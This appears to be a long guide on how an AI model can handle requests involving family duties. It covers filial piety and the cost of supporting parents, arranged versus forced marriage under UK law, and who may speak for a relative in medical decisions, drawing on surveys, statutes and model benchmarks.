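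Distinguishing reciprocal from authoritarian filial piety also changes what an assistant can infer from a user's country. *Employers’ Perspectives of Caregiver-Friendly Workplace Policies for Caregiver-Employees Caring for Older Adults* cites a study that compared Asian Singaporeans with non-Asian Australians. Their average scores for reciprocal filial piety were almost the same (34.4 and 34.2). The Singaporeans scored higher on authoritarian filial piety (21.6 against 19.4), but if the scores follow bell curves, the two groups' scores still overlap by about 85%.

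Filial piety means different things in different families, so an assistant shouldn't assume that it applies in the same way to all Asian users and to nobody else. Suppose a user asks for help telling her mother that she won't be home for Lunar New Year. One mother would mainly want to hear that her daughter misses her, while another would expect an apology for breaking a rule. The assistant could know that both families value filial piety and still write the wrong message to one of them.

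### How many people think children must provide care?

Question 38 of the World Values Survey's seventh wave, which ran from 2017 to 2021, presents the statement "Adult children have the duty to provide long-term care for their parents". People choose one of five answers, from "agree strongly" to "disagree strongly".

| Answer | China, 2018 | Germany, 2017–18 |
|---|---|---|
| Agree strongly | 62.0% | 10.5% |
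| Agree | 36.2% | 37.2% |
| Neither | 0.6% | 15.1% |
| Disagree | 0.9% | 28.2% |
| Disagree strongly | 0.0% | 8.0% |

These counts are unweighted, so the true national figures may differ a little, but the gap is large. If we picked one respondent at random from each country, the Chinese respondent would agree more strongly than the German about three times in four, and the German would agree more strongly about one time in twenty. In Iraq, none of the 1,200 respondents disagreed strongly. A user's country is much better evidence of their views on duties to parents than of their values in general.

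Within Germany, though, the country label is nearly useless for predicting who holds which view. Two Germans picked at random would give opposite answers about a third of the time. Siblings probably agree more often than strangers do, but a German brother and sister could easily have opposite views about what they owe their own mother.

Belief in duties to parents also doesn't follow a simple east–west split in Europe. *Children’s sense of what they owe aging parents varies across Europe*, which summarises an article from the Institute for Family Studies, reports 93% agreement in Georgia and 84% in Russia, but 73% in France and 70% in Ukraine. An assistant that assumed a Ukrainian user had stricter views than a French one would be relying on a stereotype.

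Even the Chinese result leaves most of the brother request open. The survey question is about care, which may or may not include money. It doesn't cover which child should provide the care, how much is enough, or whether the duty still holds if the parent treated the child badly. Two brothers in Wuhan could both answer "strongly agree" and still argue over who should pay for their mother's hip operation.

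### What does the law require?

Some countries require adult children to support parents in need, but the rules differ considerably. Pennsylvania is one of more than 20 US states with a filial support law.

| Place | Who must pay | When | What can excuse a child |
|---|---|---|---|
| India | Adult children and grandchildren | The parent can't live on their own earnings and property; a tribunal can order up to 10,000 rupees a month | The main 2007 law has no stated exception for neglectful parents |
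| Singapore | Adult children | The parent lives in Singapore, is 60 or older (or younger but infirm), and can't meet basic needs | The child can't afford it; a tribunal can also reduce or refuse payments to a parent who abandoned, abused or neglected the child |
| China | Adult children, or grandchildren if the children have died or can't pay | The parent can't work or is struggling financially | The Civil Code has no stated exception for neglectful parents, and giving up an inheritance doesn't end the duty |
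| Germany | Adult children, in proportion to their means | The parent can't cover their own needs; a welfare office can generally reclaim its costs only from a child who earns over €100,000 a year | The parent grossly neglected their own duty to support the child, or did the child serious wrong |
| Pennsylvania | Adult children, as well as the parent's spouse | The parent is indigent | The child can't afford it, or the parent abandoned them for ten years of their childhood |

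Since a 2023 amendment to Singapore's law, parents with a record of abuse, neglect or abandonment have needed the tribunal's permission to apply for maintenance from their children. Singapore's government often appeals to filial piety, but on this point its law is closer to the gratitude account than to the story of Shun.

Philosophers disagree about what children owe parents who disown them, and the question has also come up in court. In 2014, Germany's Federal Court of Justice ruled that a son had to contribute to his father's care costs, although the father had refused contact for decades and largely disinherited him. The court gave weight to the fact that the father had looked after him until adulthood.

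The laws also differ in how they divide the duty among siblings. German law divides the cost according to what each child can afford. In India, a parent can file a claim against one child, who can then ask the tribunal to add the others. In 2012, a Pennsylvania appeals court upheld an order for one son to pay about $93,000 of his mother's nursing-home bill, although she had a husband and two other grown children.

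An assistant should look up the law whenever the answer depends on it, because income limits and exceptions can change. It also needs to know where both the parent and the child live. If a mother lives in Punjab and her son lives in Munich, it may take a lawyer to work out which country's law applies and whether anyone could enforce it.

Looking up the law doesn't settle the moral question. A brother in Munich who earns €60,000 is probably safe from claims by the German welfare office, but his sister may still be right that he should help. He may also have a good reason not to. If the assistant declared that he had a duty, it would be choosing between disputed philosophical accounts of what children owe their parents, based on one sibling's word. It can still help the user state their own view forcefully. If the user asks for its opinion, it can answer, provided it gives its reasons and says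 which facts would change its mind.

### Writing to the brother

Suppose a user says, "Write to my brother, who sends nothing home for our mother." The assistant can infer that the brother probably lives somewhere else, and that the user thinks he should be sending money and wants the message to address this. "Our mother" suggests that the two are siblings, although in some families a cousin counts as a brother and an aunt as a mother.

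"Sends nothing" is only what the user knows or believes. The brother might pay the mother's rent directly, be in debt, or have offered money that she refused. The user also doesn't say whether the mother is short of money, whether she knows about the message, or which sibling is older. The assistant shouldn't guess the birth order from a name or a country.

Splitting a parent's costs equally between siblings can be quite unfair, even though it may seem like a neutral assumption. Suppose a user's mother needs €300 a month, and the user takes home €4,500 a month while the user's brother takes home €1,500. If they split the cost equally, each pays €150, which is 10% of the brother's income but only about 3% of the user's. If they pay in proportion to income, he pays €75 and the user pays €225. Neither split accounts for the hours one of them may spend driving her to the clinic. Daughters do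 much of this unpaid care, so a rule that counts only money will often favour sons.

The assistant can write a usable draft without settling any of this:

> Hi [name], I want to talk to you about money for Mum. As far as I know, you're not sending anything home, and I'd like you to help. If there's something I don't know about, please tell me. Can we talk this week about what she needs and what you could manage?

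The draft keeps the user's complaint and request for help, so an angry message doesn't become a timid one. "As far as I know" leaves room for a payment the user hasn't heard about. "What you could manage" doesn't commit the brother to paying half the cost, or all of it because he is the eldest son. The assistant shouldn't add details to make him feel guilty, such as a mother who cries when he doesn't call, unless the user has mentioned them.

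The assistant could ask one question below the draft: "Have you and your brother ever agreed who would pay for what?" The answer could change the message considerably.

If the user says they agreed on €100 each and he stopped paying in March, the message can say so and be blunter. If the user says, "He's the eldest, so it's his job," the assistant can include this as the user's own view: "You're the eldest, and I've always expected you to take the lead on this." The assistant doesn't have to agree, and it shouldn't add that every family works this way.

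The user might instead reply, "No, he hasn't spoken to her since she threw him out at sixteen." Asking the brother for money would then probably fail, and under several of the accounts above he would have a serious reason to refuse. The assistant should point out that he may feel he owes his mother nothing, and offer a version that asks him to help the user instead. A brother who won't give their mother money might still pay for a carer one day a week so that his sister can rest.

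If the user wants to add "you're legally required to pay", the assistant should first ask where the mother and brother live and check the law there. The warning could be accurate in Pennsylvania if the brother can afford to pay. It could be misleading in Germany if his income is well below the limit, and he could find that out in a few minutes.

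## How can an assistant tell an arranged marriage from a forced one?

A wrong guess about whether a marriage is arranged or forced can put someone in danger. In an arranged marriage, relatives find or propose the spouse, and both parties are free to refuse. In a forced marriage, at least one party doesn't freely consent or is unable to consent. A request may look the same in either case, since both can involve parents who chose the man, booked the hall and introduced the couple a week before the wedding. The assistant needs to know whether each person could refuse and what would happen if they did.

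### From a free choice to no choice

| Who chooses | Example | Kind of marriage |
|---|---|---|
| The couple | They meet at work and tell their parents later | Self-chosen |
| The couple, after a family introduction | An aunt introduces them, and they date for a year | Self-chosen, with help |
| Parents and child together | The parents suggest three men and she picks one | Arranged |
| Parents, with a veto for the child | The parents propose one man, and she can turn him down | Arranged |
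| Parents, with a costly veto | She can turn him down, but her father says he will never speak to her again | Disputed |
| Parents, by coercion | Her brothers threaten to beat her if she refuses | Forced |

A user who writes "it's an arranged marriage" could mean several kinds of match. In focus groups described in *Socioeconomic benefits and limited parent–offspring disagreement in arranged marriages in Nepal*, people used the term for matches made with or without the child's approval. Some also used it when the child had found the partner and the family had only approved.

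The bride and groom can also have different amounts of say in the same marriage. In *Arranged Marriage*, Allendorf (2024) gives the example of a groom who picks from several women his parents consider suitable, while the bride has no say. Among people who married in Nepal's Chitwan Valley between 2008 and 2012, a third of the women but a tenth of the men said their parents alone had chosen their spouse. A groom's enthusiasm is therefore poor evidence that the bride agrees.

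Around 1900, parents arranged marriages in much of the world, though not among ordinary people in northwest Europe. The custom has since nearly disappeared in some countries. About a fifth of Chinese people born in the 1920s and 1930s had arranged marriages, compared with almost none of those born in the 1990s. If an assistant assumes that Asian parents choose their children's spouses, its assumption will be decades out of date in Shanghai.

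### Who chose the husband in India

The India Human Development Survey, which covers more than 40,000 households, asks women to say who chose their husbands. The table uses figures from IHDS (2026), and the last column is the remainder.

| Survey round | She chose alone | She and her parents chose together | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2004–05 | 6% | 58% | 36% |
| 2011–12 | 5% | 60% | 35% |
| 2022–24 | 12% | 67% | 21% |

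*The Decline of Arranged Marriage* (Allendorf and Pandian, 2016) traces the change further back, using the first two rounds to compare women by the decade they married. Parents alone chose the husband in half of the marriages of the 1970s but in only about a third of those between 2000 and 2012. Most of the difference came from daughters joining their parents in the decision, as women who chose alone still made up only 6% of the later group.

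How much say a bride has varies a good deal by region. In more than half of north Indian marriages in the 2000s, the bride had no say, while in the south, daughters and parents chose together in nearly 90%. Marriage practices have changed less in at least one part of Bangladesh, where *The impact of market integration on arranged marriages in Matlab, Bangladesh* found that only 5.8% of 1,598 marriages were not fully arranged.

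A very short acquaintance before marriage is ordinary in India, though someone used to dating might see it as a sign of force. Allendorf and Pandian found that 58% of women who chose their husbands jointly with their parents first met them on the wedding day, as did over a third of women who said they chose alone. Some had already talked on the phone or seen a photograph. Many young Indians also want an arranged marriage. In 2012, 88% of girls and 80% of boys aged 15 to 18 told interviewers they would prefer one.

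Arranged marriages don't necessarily turn out worse than others. In the Chitwan Valley, 45% of people whose parents chose their spouse said they loved that spouse very much, compared with 44% of people who chose their own. A more careful comparison found somewhat lower satisfaction in arranged marriages, but an assistant still has no good reason to steer a willing user away from one.

The Indian survey can't show how many women were free to refuse, because it records only whether they had a say. A woman whose parents never consulted her might have been able to stop the wedding by objecting, while another might have helped choose between two men after her father threatened her with violence if she married neither.

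### What the law counts as consent

The United Nations' 1962 convention on consent to marriage requires both parties to give their "full and free consent", normally in person, before an official and witnesses. Governments must set a minimum age, but the convention doesn't specify one. The 1979 convention on discrimination against women gives women the same right as men to choose a spouse freely, and states that a child's betrothal or marriage should have no legal effect.

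Consenting to a spouse is slightly different from choosing one. A woman who can accept or reject her parents' candidate has the right to consent. She also has the right to choose only if she could propose somebody else or stay single.

These treaties bind governments, so an assistant usually needs to know the national law. The UK government's *Multi-agency statutory guidance for dealing with forced marriage and multi-agency practice guidelines*, last updated in April 2023, explains the law in England and Wales. What counts as an offence depends on who is getting married.

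| Person | What makes it a crime |
|---|---|
| An adult who can consent | Using violence, threats or other coercion to bring the marriage about, when the offender knows or ought to know that the adult may not be consenting freely |
| An adult who lacks the mental capacity to consent | Doing anything intended to bring the marriage about, even without coercion |
| Anyone under 18 | Doing anything intended to make them marry before their 18th birthday, even without coercion |

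The maximum sentence is seven years in prison. The rule on minors took effect on 27 February 2023, when the minimum age for marriage also rose to 18. Before that, 16- and 17-year-olds could marry with the consent of their parents or a court. A father who gently persuades his willing 17-year-old daughter to marry now commits a crime. The law also covers religious and customary ceremonies that have no legal force. It is a separate offence to trick an adult into going abroad so that relatives can coerce them into marriage there.

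A court can also step in before a wedding by making a Forced Marriage Protection Order, which can, for example, require relatives to hand over passports. The person at risk or a local authority can apply, as can anyone else with the court's permission. In an emergency, a judge can make the order without telling the family first. Breaking the order can lead to five years in prison. A forced marriage isn't automatically void, so the victim may need an annulment or a divorce.

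### Counting forced marriages

The latest international estimate is that 22 million people were living in forced marriages in 2021, or 2.8 in every thousand. About two-thirds were women and girls. The figures come from *Global Estimates of Modern Slavery* (2022), a joint report by the UN's labour agency (ILO), its migration agency (IOM) and the human rights group Walk Free.

Between 2017 and 2021, interviewers in 75 countries asked 109,798 people whether anyone had forced them or a close relative to marry. To avoid overcounting, they later asked whether the person who married had consented. Researchers used regional patterns to estimate figures for countries without surveys. They had no surveys from North America, for example, so they grouped it with most of Europe. The resulting estimate of people in forced marriages was 6.6 million higher than the one for 2016, but the method had changed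 and the pandemic had disrupted data collection, so the true rise is uncertain.

The main dispute is about children. Two UN committees consider every child marriage forced, because a child can't give full, free and informed consent. The estimate of 22 million includes only marriages that people themselves described as forced. UNICEF estimates that about 650 million living women and girls married before 18. That figure includes women who have since been widowed or divorced, so the two totals aren't directly comparable, but the committees' definition would give a much higher number than 22 million.

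Adults' own descriptions can mislead too. The estimated rate of forced marriage in Asia and the Pacific was 3.3 per thousand people. Even if only half the population were married, that would be less than 1% of married people, while 31% of Indian brides in the 2000s had no say in the choice of husband. India's rate may be well above the regional average, but most women without a say evidently don't tell interviewers that anyone forced them. Many may have been content with the choice. Others may never have known they could object, and the UK government notes that victims often don't recognise their own marriage as forced. An assistant will therefore learn more by asking "What would happen if you said no?" than by asking "Are you being forced?"

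The Forced Marriage Unit (2026), a British government team that advises victims and professionals, handled 406 cases in 2025, 15 of which concerned female genital mutilation.

- 40% involved someone under 18.
- 26% involved a man or boy.
- 18% involved someone who might lack the capacity to consent, and most of these were male.
- 14% had no link to another country, up from 6% in 2024.

The Forced Marriage Unit had 240 cases in 2024, but the increase in 2025 is hard to interpret because the unit widened its definition of a case that year. Total contacts are a better guide because they include general enquiries as well as cases. They rose by 59%, from 812 (Forced Marriage Unit, 2025) to 1,295, though more training for teachers and social workers could explain much of that rise. Only 14% of the 2025 cases came from victims themselves, so an assistant may well hear about a forced marriage from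 a worried friend.

### Which facts make consent doubtful?

Violence and threats are the clearest signs of a forced marriage, and the threats can be against someone other than the user, such as a boyfriend or a younger sister. Most other signs can have innocent explanations. A mother who holds her daughter's passport may be planning to stop her from leaving, or she may keep everyone's passports in one drawer. Holding the passport is stronger evidence of force if the daughter has asked for it and her mother has refused.

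Travel matters because it cuts a person off from other sources of help. Someone taken to a remote village may have no phone or money, may not speak the language, and may find that the local police take her back to her relatives. The stated purpose of the trip is weak evidence that she is safe. The UK government describes the case of Camille, whose father took her to Afghanistan at 16 to visit her sick grandfather, then told her when they arrived that she would marry a cousin in two weeks. A lack of travel plans isn't reassuring either, because some British cases have no link abroad.

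Depending on family makes a marriage harder to refuse. A student whose parents pay her rent has fewer options than one who controls her own salary. Somebody with a disability may rely on the relatives arranging the marriage for meals and medicine. Families sometimes arrange a marriage so that a disabled son will have a carer after his parents die. The motive is kind, but the marriage is still forced if he can't understand what marriage involves. A learning disability doesn't by itself show that he can't understand this.

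The UK government also lists being withdrawn from education, a sudden engagement to a stranger, the death of a parent, and older siblings who were forced to marry as warning signs. If an elder daughter refuses, the family may turn to her younger sister. But the government warns against assuming that a marriage is forced because of one or more of these signs alone. It also says many young victims do well at school and come from warm, stable homes, so a user who writes "my parents are lovely" may still be in danger.

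Ethnicity is a poor clue. Pakistan was involved in 165 of the unit's cases in 2025, more than any other country. But about 1.6 million people in England and Wales described themselves as Pakistani in the 2021 census, so there was roughly one case for every 10,000 of them. Even if the true number were fifty times higher, an assistant that suspected force whenever a user with a Pakistani name mentioned a wedding would nearly always be wrong.

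### When refusing is possible but costly

Suppose a 24-year-old woman tells her parents she doesn't want to marry the man they have chosen. Her mother cries for a week. Her father says that people will talk, and that her younger sister may now struggle to find a husband. Nobody threatens her, and in the end she agrees.

English courts have applied different tests for whether a marriage was forced. In 1971, the Court of Appeal refused to annul a Sikh bride's marriage because she had gone through with the wedding out of respect for her parents rather than fear. In 1982, it annulled the marriage of a 19-year-old Hindu woman whose parents had threatened to throw her out if she refused. The court asked whether the pressure had overcome her will, and didn't require a threat to her life or liberty.

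Current definitions of coercion include emotional and financial pressure. In the international estimate, emotional threats and verbal abuse were the most common means of coercion, reported in half of cases, while violence and threats of violence accounted for 19%. The ILO, Walk Free and IOM count it as coercion when a parent threatens self-harm, says the family's reputation will be ruined, or threatens to cut the child off. The father who talked about gossip has used coercion if this definition is read broadly, but on a narrower reading he has only made an accurate prediction.

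An assistant can usefully distinguish consequences that relatives impose to get a yes from those that would follow a refusal anyway. A father who stops paying his daughter's tuition until she agrees is using the money to pressure her. A mother who is sad about the refusal isn't imposing a penalty, though her sadness may be harder to bear. The distinction fails when a parent exaggerates grief to get their way, or sincerely says they couldn't live with the shame.

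Refusing an arranged match can also leave a woman without a safety net. Allendorf reports that when an arranged marriage fails in South Asia, the wife's family is usually expected to take her back, but a woman who chose her own husband may lose that claim. A woman who accepts a match partly to keep this protection may be deciding sensibly. But as with other adaptive preferences, her agreement deserves less weight if she had no tolerable alternative.

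An assistant can ask the 24-year-old what she wants and what she fears, tell her that she may still say no, and help her with either choice, all without deciding whether the marriage is legally forced. If she is afraid of her family, or thinks they would go ahead without her agreement, the assistant should treat the marriage as potentially forced, because missing a forced marriage could leave her married and in another country, while wrongly suspecting one may offend her and waste a few minutes.

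### Why ordinary advice can do harm

The UK government tells professionals who suspect a forced marriage not to talk to the parents or ask a sympathetic relative to mediate, though both are decent advice for most family disputes. Relatives who learn that someone has sought help may punish her, deny everything and bring the wedding forward. Families have murdered people during mediation. Professionals also shouldn't use relatives, neighbours or community leaders as interpreters, who may mislead them or press the victim to give in.

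These warnings come from casework, not from trials, and officials mostly see the cases that went badly, so we can't tell from them how often a conversation with parents would have worked. But a victim can't undo a failed conversation, and she can still talk to her parents after getting specialist advice.

Advice that favours independence can be just as dangerous as advice that favours family harmony. If a woman being forced to marry follows the advice "Tell them firmly that you won't do it", she reveals her refusal to the people who hold her passport. The ten-country audit found that models gave strongly individualist advice about an arranged match, but the user in that prompt mentioned no threats, tickets or missing documents, so the audit's scores can't show whether a model would notice danger or whether its encouragement would be safe to follow.

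A better test would start with an ordinary engagement and add one fact at a time. It would record when the model stopped suggesting talking to the family, and whether its advice suited the user's country. It would also need many consensual arranged marriages, because otherwise a model that sent every engaged user to a helpline would get full marks.

Professionals in Britain follow a "one chance" rule, which means their first conversation with a victim may be their last. The Scottish Government's *Forced Marriage Practitioner Guidance* (2014) tells them to see the person alone, accept what they say and promise not to inform the family. An assistant can't check who else is in the room, but it can ask whether anyone else reads the user's messages. It should put the most important information first, in case the user has to close the chat. If it has access to the user's email, it mustn't contact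 a parent to check their story.

### A father asks for a matrimonial profile

A user writes, "Write a matrimonial profile for my daughter. She's 27 and a dentist in Leicester." Parents often post such profiles, and nothing here suggests force. The assistant should write a short profile from the facts given, leave gaps for her interests and what she wants in a husband, and ask, "Has she told you what she's looking for?" It shouldn't add a warning about forced marriage or invent a preference about caste or religion.

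His next message could change the reply considerably.

| The father adds | What the assistant should do |
|---|---|
| "She asked me to put it up" | Finish the profile, using her preferences |
| "She hasn't seen it yet" | Write a draft for her to correct, and suggest that he post nothing until she agrees |
| "She says she doesn't want to marry, but she'll come round" | Decline to write the profile, and offer to help him ask her what she does want |
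| "She's seeing someone unsuitable, so this must be settled by summer" | Decline, and say that she has to be free to refuse |
| "Actually, she's 17, and we'd like the wedding this year" | Decline, and explain that arranging this is a crime in England and Wales even if she is willing |
| "She has a learning disability and needs someone to look after her when we're gone" | Hold off until a professional has assessed whether she can consent to marriage, and offer to help plan her future care |

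The father with the summer deadline may only hope that a nicer man will change his daughter's mind. But preventing an "unsuitable" relationship is a common motive for forced marriage, and a woman who already has a partner probably isn't looking for a husband. The assistant should keep this refusal short, because listing the warning signs that teachers look for would show a controlling father what to hide.

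### A student's parents have booked a flight and a wedding

Another user writes, "My parents have booked flights to Lahore and a wedding in July. Can you email my tutor to say I'll miss my resits?" The user doesn't say whose wedding it is. The assistant should ask, "Is it your wedding, and is it what you want?"

The assistant can write the email if the wedding is her cousin's and she is looking forward to it, or if she is the bride and replies, "Yes, it's mine! We've been talking since last year." If she says, "It's mine. I've only met him once, but he seems nice," the short acquaintance isn't a reason for alarm, and the assistant needs to ask only one more question: "Would your parents be all right with it if you changed your mind?"

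Suppose she replies instead, "I told them no and they booked it anyway." The email to the tutor can wait. If she is an adult in Britain, the assistant could write:

> You have the right to say no to this. Can anyone else see this chat or your phone? The Forced Marriage Unit gives confidential advice on 020 7008 0151 on weekdays, and you can call 999 if you're in danger. It's much safer to get help before you travel, and to stay off the plane if you can. It's also safer not to tell your family you're looking for help until you've spoken to the unit.

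If the user then says she is 17, the marriage would be a crime under the law of England and Wales even if she agreed to it. The assistant should encourage her to tell the person responsible for child protection at her school or college, or to call the police. If she lives in Ohio, the assistant should look up a local service, because a British helpline would be of little use. If the flight leaves tonight, she should call the police now, or tell airport staff or a border officer if she is already at the airport.

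If she feels that she has no choice but to travel, the UK government advises her to memorise the unit's number, take a hidden phone that works abroad and some local cash, and leave her passport details and the address with a friend she trusts. She should agree a return date with the friend and write a statement asking them to act if she isn't back by then. She should also tell the unit if she has a second nationality, because that can limit the help an embassy can give. Camille got home because she managed to message a friend, who told a teacher. A court order served on her mother in England secured her return, and she went back to living with her parents while the order was in force.

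The student might reject all of this and ask for a letter telling her parents how she feels. An assistant would normally write what an adult asks for, but here it should first explain that the letter could lead her parents to bring the wedding forward, and urge her to speak to the unit before she sends anything. If she still wants to tell them in person, the unit or a social worker may be able to arrange a supervised meeting somewhere safe.

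## When may one relative decide or speak for another?

A father writing a matrimonial profile can show his daughter the draft before he posts it, but in many proxy requests the absent relative never sees what the assistant wrote. A wife might ask the assistant to turn down a job offer on her husband's behalf, or a son might ask it to reply to the hospital for his mother. Each claims some authority over the relative, which can come from the law, the relative's permission, or only custom.

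| Source of authority | Example | How far it reaches |
|---|---|---|
| Law | A six-year-old's parent, or a court-appointed guardian | The decisions the law assigns, and no others |
| Permission | "Mum asked me to deal with the hospital" | Whatever she asked for, until she changes her mind |
| Custom alone | "I'm the eldest son, so I decide" | Only as far as the absent adult accepts it |

Legal authority is often narrower than relatives think. In England, being next of kin doesn't entitle anyone to consent to treatment for an adult who can decide for herself, and a power of attorney for health takes effect only once she can't. Other legal systems give relatives more of a role. China's Civil Code requires doctors to explain treatment to the patient, but lets them turn to close relatives when that is impossible or inappropriate.

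A family custom can give one relative permission to act for another if the absent person accepts it. Supporters of relational autonomy would point out that a mother who wants her eldest son to handle everything has made her own choice. The assistant can't check what she wants, but it can ask the son, "Has she asked you to handle this?" It should also consider what would happen if his claim were false. She can move back an appointment he changed without her permission, but if he hides an illness from her, she may lose months in which she could have made plans.

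### Should the doctor tell the patient?

Medical consent is the best-studied case of relatives deciding for one another. For *Ethnicity and Attitudes Toward Patient Autonomy* (1995), Blackhall, Murphy and colleagues interviewed 800 people aged 65 and over at senior centres in Los Angeles County, 200 from each of four ethnic groups. The researchers described a patient with incurable cancer and asked what the doctor should say and who should decide about life support.

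| Group | Tell the patient the diagnosis | Tell the patient they will probably die | Patient should decide about life support |
|---|---|---|---|
| African American | 88% | 63% | 60% |
| European American | 87% | 69% | 65% |
| Mexican American | 65% | 48% | 41% |
| Korean American | 47% | 35% | 28% |

At least 90% of each group thought the doctor should tell the family. Most Korean Americans (57%) and 45% of Mexican Americans wanted the family to decide about life support.

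Ethnicity predicted these answers better than income, education or age did, but it was still a poor guide to any one person's view. Two Korean Americans picked at random from the sample would disagree half the time about whether to tell the patient the diagnosis. Among Korean Americans, only 25% of those over 80 favoured telling the patient, compared with 52% of the others.

Support for telling patients their diagnosis also did not always come with support for letting them decide. Mexican Americans who used more English and mixed more with English speakers were more likely to favour telling the patient the diagnosis (83% against 60%), but no more likely to want the patient to make the decision about life support.

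Medical custom can change quickly, too. In 1961, 90% of American doctors in one survey didn't tell patients they had cancer. By 1979, 97% had a policy of telling them.

### What patients in Asia want now

Several East Asian countries have since moved in the same direction. Blackhall and colleagues cited surveys from around 1990 in which Japanese doctors rarely told patients they had cancer. By 2016, hospitals in Japan's national cancer registry reported telling about 94% of patients. In South Korea, Young Ho Yun and colleagues found in 2004 that 96% of cancer patients and 77% of relatives wanted patients to be told if their illness was terminal.

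Doctors have been slower to disclose prognosis than diagnosis. *Communication in Cancer Care in Asia* cites a Japanese survey in which only 39% of patients with advanced cancer recognised that it was incurable. But it also cites an American study in which 69% of patients with advanced lung cancer didn't report understanding that chemotherapy was very unlikely to cure them, so telling patients directly doesn't guarantee that they understand.

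In China, relatives still often conceal a cancer diagnosis from patients who want to know it. *Family Disclosure of a Cancer Diagnosis to Patients* (Hu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) cites a meta-analysis in which about 90% of cancer patients wanted to know their diagnosis, while 50% of relatives concealed it. By these figures, roughly 10 of every 100 patients don't want to know, and 50 have relatives who conceal the diagnosis. Even if all 10 were among those 50, the other 40, or four in five, would want to know.

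The two percentages come from different studies and have wide margins of error. If we take the least favourable end of each range, the share drops from four in five to about two in five. Patients who agree to answer questions about cancer may also be unusually keen to know. Still, a relative who says "she wouldn't want to know" is wrong often enough that somebody should check.

Hu and colleagues also interviewed 41 relatives of cancer patients at five hospitals in Jiangsu, a wealthy coastal province. Most described a family discussion that ended when someone with standing gave an opinion. In one family, the eldest uncle refused to let anyone tell the grandmother. His youngest brother, who was paying most of the bills, agreed, and everyone else went along. Relatives called a tumour "a lump" and chemotherapy "medicine to help the body recover", and some asked the doctor to use the same words.

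Doctors often let the family decide what to tell a patient, even when they disagree with the practice. In a survey of 190 medical staff in Nanjing, 70.5% supported telling patients directly, but 72.1% left the decision to the family.

Many relatives conceal a diagnosis because they fear the news will destroy the patient's hope. Hu and colleagues cite a review of 23 studies in which telling patients didn't lower their quality of life, and fully informed patients had more vitality. But informed patients may have been healthier to begin with. According to the interviews, families judged whether the patient could cope before telling them, and often waited until treatment was going well.

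The gap between diagnosis and prognosis also appears outside East Asia. In *Disclosure of gynecological cancer diagnosis* (2026), a Saudi study, 90.5% of participants preferred doctors to disclose a cancer diagnosis plainly, but only 36.3% of patients and 6.7% of clinicians supported disclosing a bad prognosis. *I want to live, but …* reports that 94% of 300 patients at one Indian cancer centre wanted details of their diagnosis and treatment. However, *What Is a Good Death in South Asia?* cites a study of dialysis patients in Pakistan in which nearly a quarter didn't put great emphasis on knowing their prognosis.

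### Asking the patient, and why some people object

Blackhall and colleagues recommended that doctors ask patients whether they want to know about their illness and whether they want to make decisions themselves or leave them to their family. The World Medical Association's Declaration of Lisbon similarly gives patients a right to information but allows them to decline it and choose who should receive it instead.

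This solution lets patients choose whether to follow the custom. A Korean American woman who wants her son to decide can leave the decision to him, and her neighbour can still decide for herself if she prefers. It also fits how people behave elsewhere. *Empowering Patient Autonomy* cites an argument that Western patients usually consult relatives and friends too, so they are individualists in theory but not in practice.

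But asking "How much do you want to know?" after a biopsy may reveal that the news is bad, because doctors don't usually ask this when the news is good. They can partly avoid this by asking every patient before the test. They can also disclose the diagnosis in stages. *Building a Cultural Perspective on Doctor-Patient Conversations* (2026) cites a study of 109 physicians in which those in India, Argentina and Brazil more often disclosed leukaemia gradually or told a relative first, while American physicians were more direct.

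The patient may also not feel free to answer. A mother whose son is interpreting may say "ask my son" because he is standing there. A private conversation with a professional interpreter would help, although some families would take it as an insult.

A deeper objection is that asking the patient at all imposes individual choice. Blackhall and colleagues describe an Italian oncologist's view that autonomy isolates and burdens people who are already very ill. On that view, a good family spares the patient from having to choose. I don't think this is a convincing reason never to ask, because the same family could be sparing one patient and silencing another, and no one can tell which without some sign from the patient. But it is a good reason to ask gently and to accept "talk to my daughter" as a complete answer.

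### How language models handle family-centred medical decisions

In *CCBENCH*, Varadarajan, Yerukola and colleagues (2026) tested whether five models adapt health advice to norms that users reveal in earlier chats, such as deferring to elders. They created 60 fictional users from six cultural backgrounds, including Afghan, Chinese and Māori. Each user followed some of their culture's norms and avoided others, and asked 52 real questions from health forums.

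When GPT-5.2 could see the earlier chats, it accommodated only 6.5% of the norms that users followed, but 51.7% of the norms they avoided. It scored 47.3% on the avoided norms without seeing the chats, so most of that success came from its ordinary answers, which already suited people who had dropped the custom. Even when the researchers told the models which norms each user followed, the best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, accommodated only 26.7% of them.

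These scores may make the models look worse than they are. GPT-5.2 wrote the checklists and graded the answers, and its grades matched those of two human annotators only 62% to 64% of the time. A model could also earn points for mentioning the family in an answer that didn't need it. Even so, a user who has said her elders make medical decisions in her home will probably get advice written for someone who decides alone.

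A model's advice may also depend on whom the request names as the decision-maker. *Rare Diseases, Common Dilemmas* (2026) found that models put autonomy first when the patient decides, the patient's welfare first when clinicians decide, and fairness first when a committee decides. It warns that models may reproduce existing authority without questioning it. If naming the family as the decision-maker has a similar effect, a son who writes "we've decided not to tell her" could get help keeping the information from her simply because he presented the decision as already made.

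The question is harder still when a person's mental capacity is impaired. In *MedEthicEval* (2025), a benchmark based on Chinese medical ethics, GPT-4 suggested that doctors and relatives might decide together once a patient can no longer understand the risks. *Incoherent by Design?* (2026), a test of models' moral consistency, uses the question of whether to lie to a dying mother with dementia. One argument in its material favors telling her the truth gently, and another permits a comforting lie.

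None of these tests involves a relative asking a model to hide a diagnosis from a competent adult. A useful test would keep the medical letter the same and vary whether the patient had asked her son to handle it, had said nothing, or had asked him what was in it. A model that left out the diagnosis equally often in all three cases would be ignoring what the patient had asked for, which is the most important fact.

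### Parents and children under 18

Parents have legal authority over their children, but it shrinks as the children grow up. The UN's 1989 Convention on the Rights of the Child, which every member state except the United States has ratified, says parents should guide children in a way that fits their "evolving capacities". The wider family or community shares this role where local custom provides for it. Children who can form a view also have the right to express it in all matters affecting them, and adults must give it weight according to the child's age and maturity.

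A child can have a right to be heard without having a right to decide. If a mother asks an assistant to book a dentist for her six-year-old, it can do so. If she wants an email moving her 15-year-old to another school, it can write one, but it should ask whether he knows and what he thinks. In some matters the older child may have the stronger legal claim. English courts have accepted since 1985 that a child under 16 can consent to medical treatment if they understand it well enough.

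Sometimes the child writes to the assistant. For *The Age of Curiosity Meets the Age of AI*, Arif, Borah and Mihalcea (2026) wrote 500 questions that children aged 7 to 11 might ask and gave them to 13 models. Another model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, scored the replies from 1 to 5 on qualities such as safety, emotional support and setting boundaries. Telling the models the user's age raised the average score by 1.67 points.

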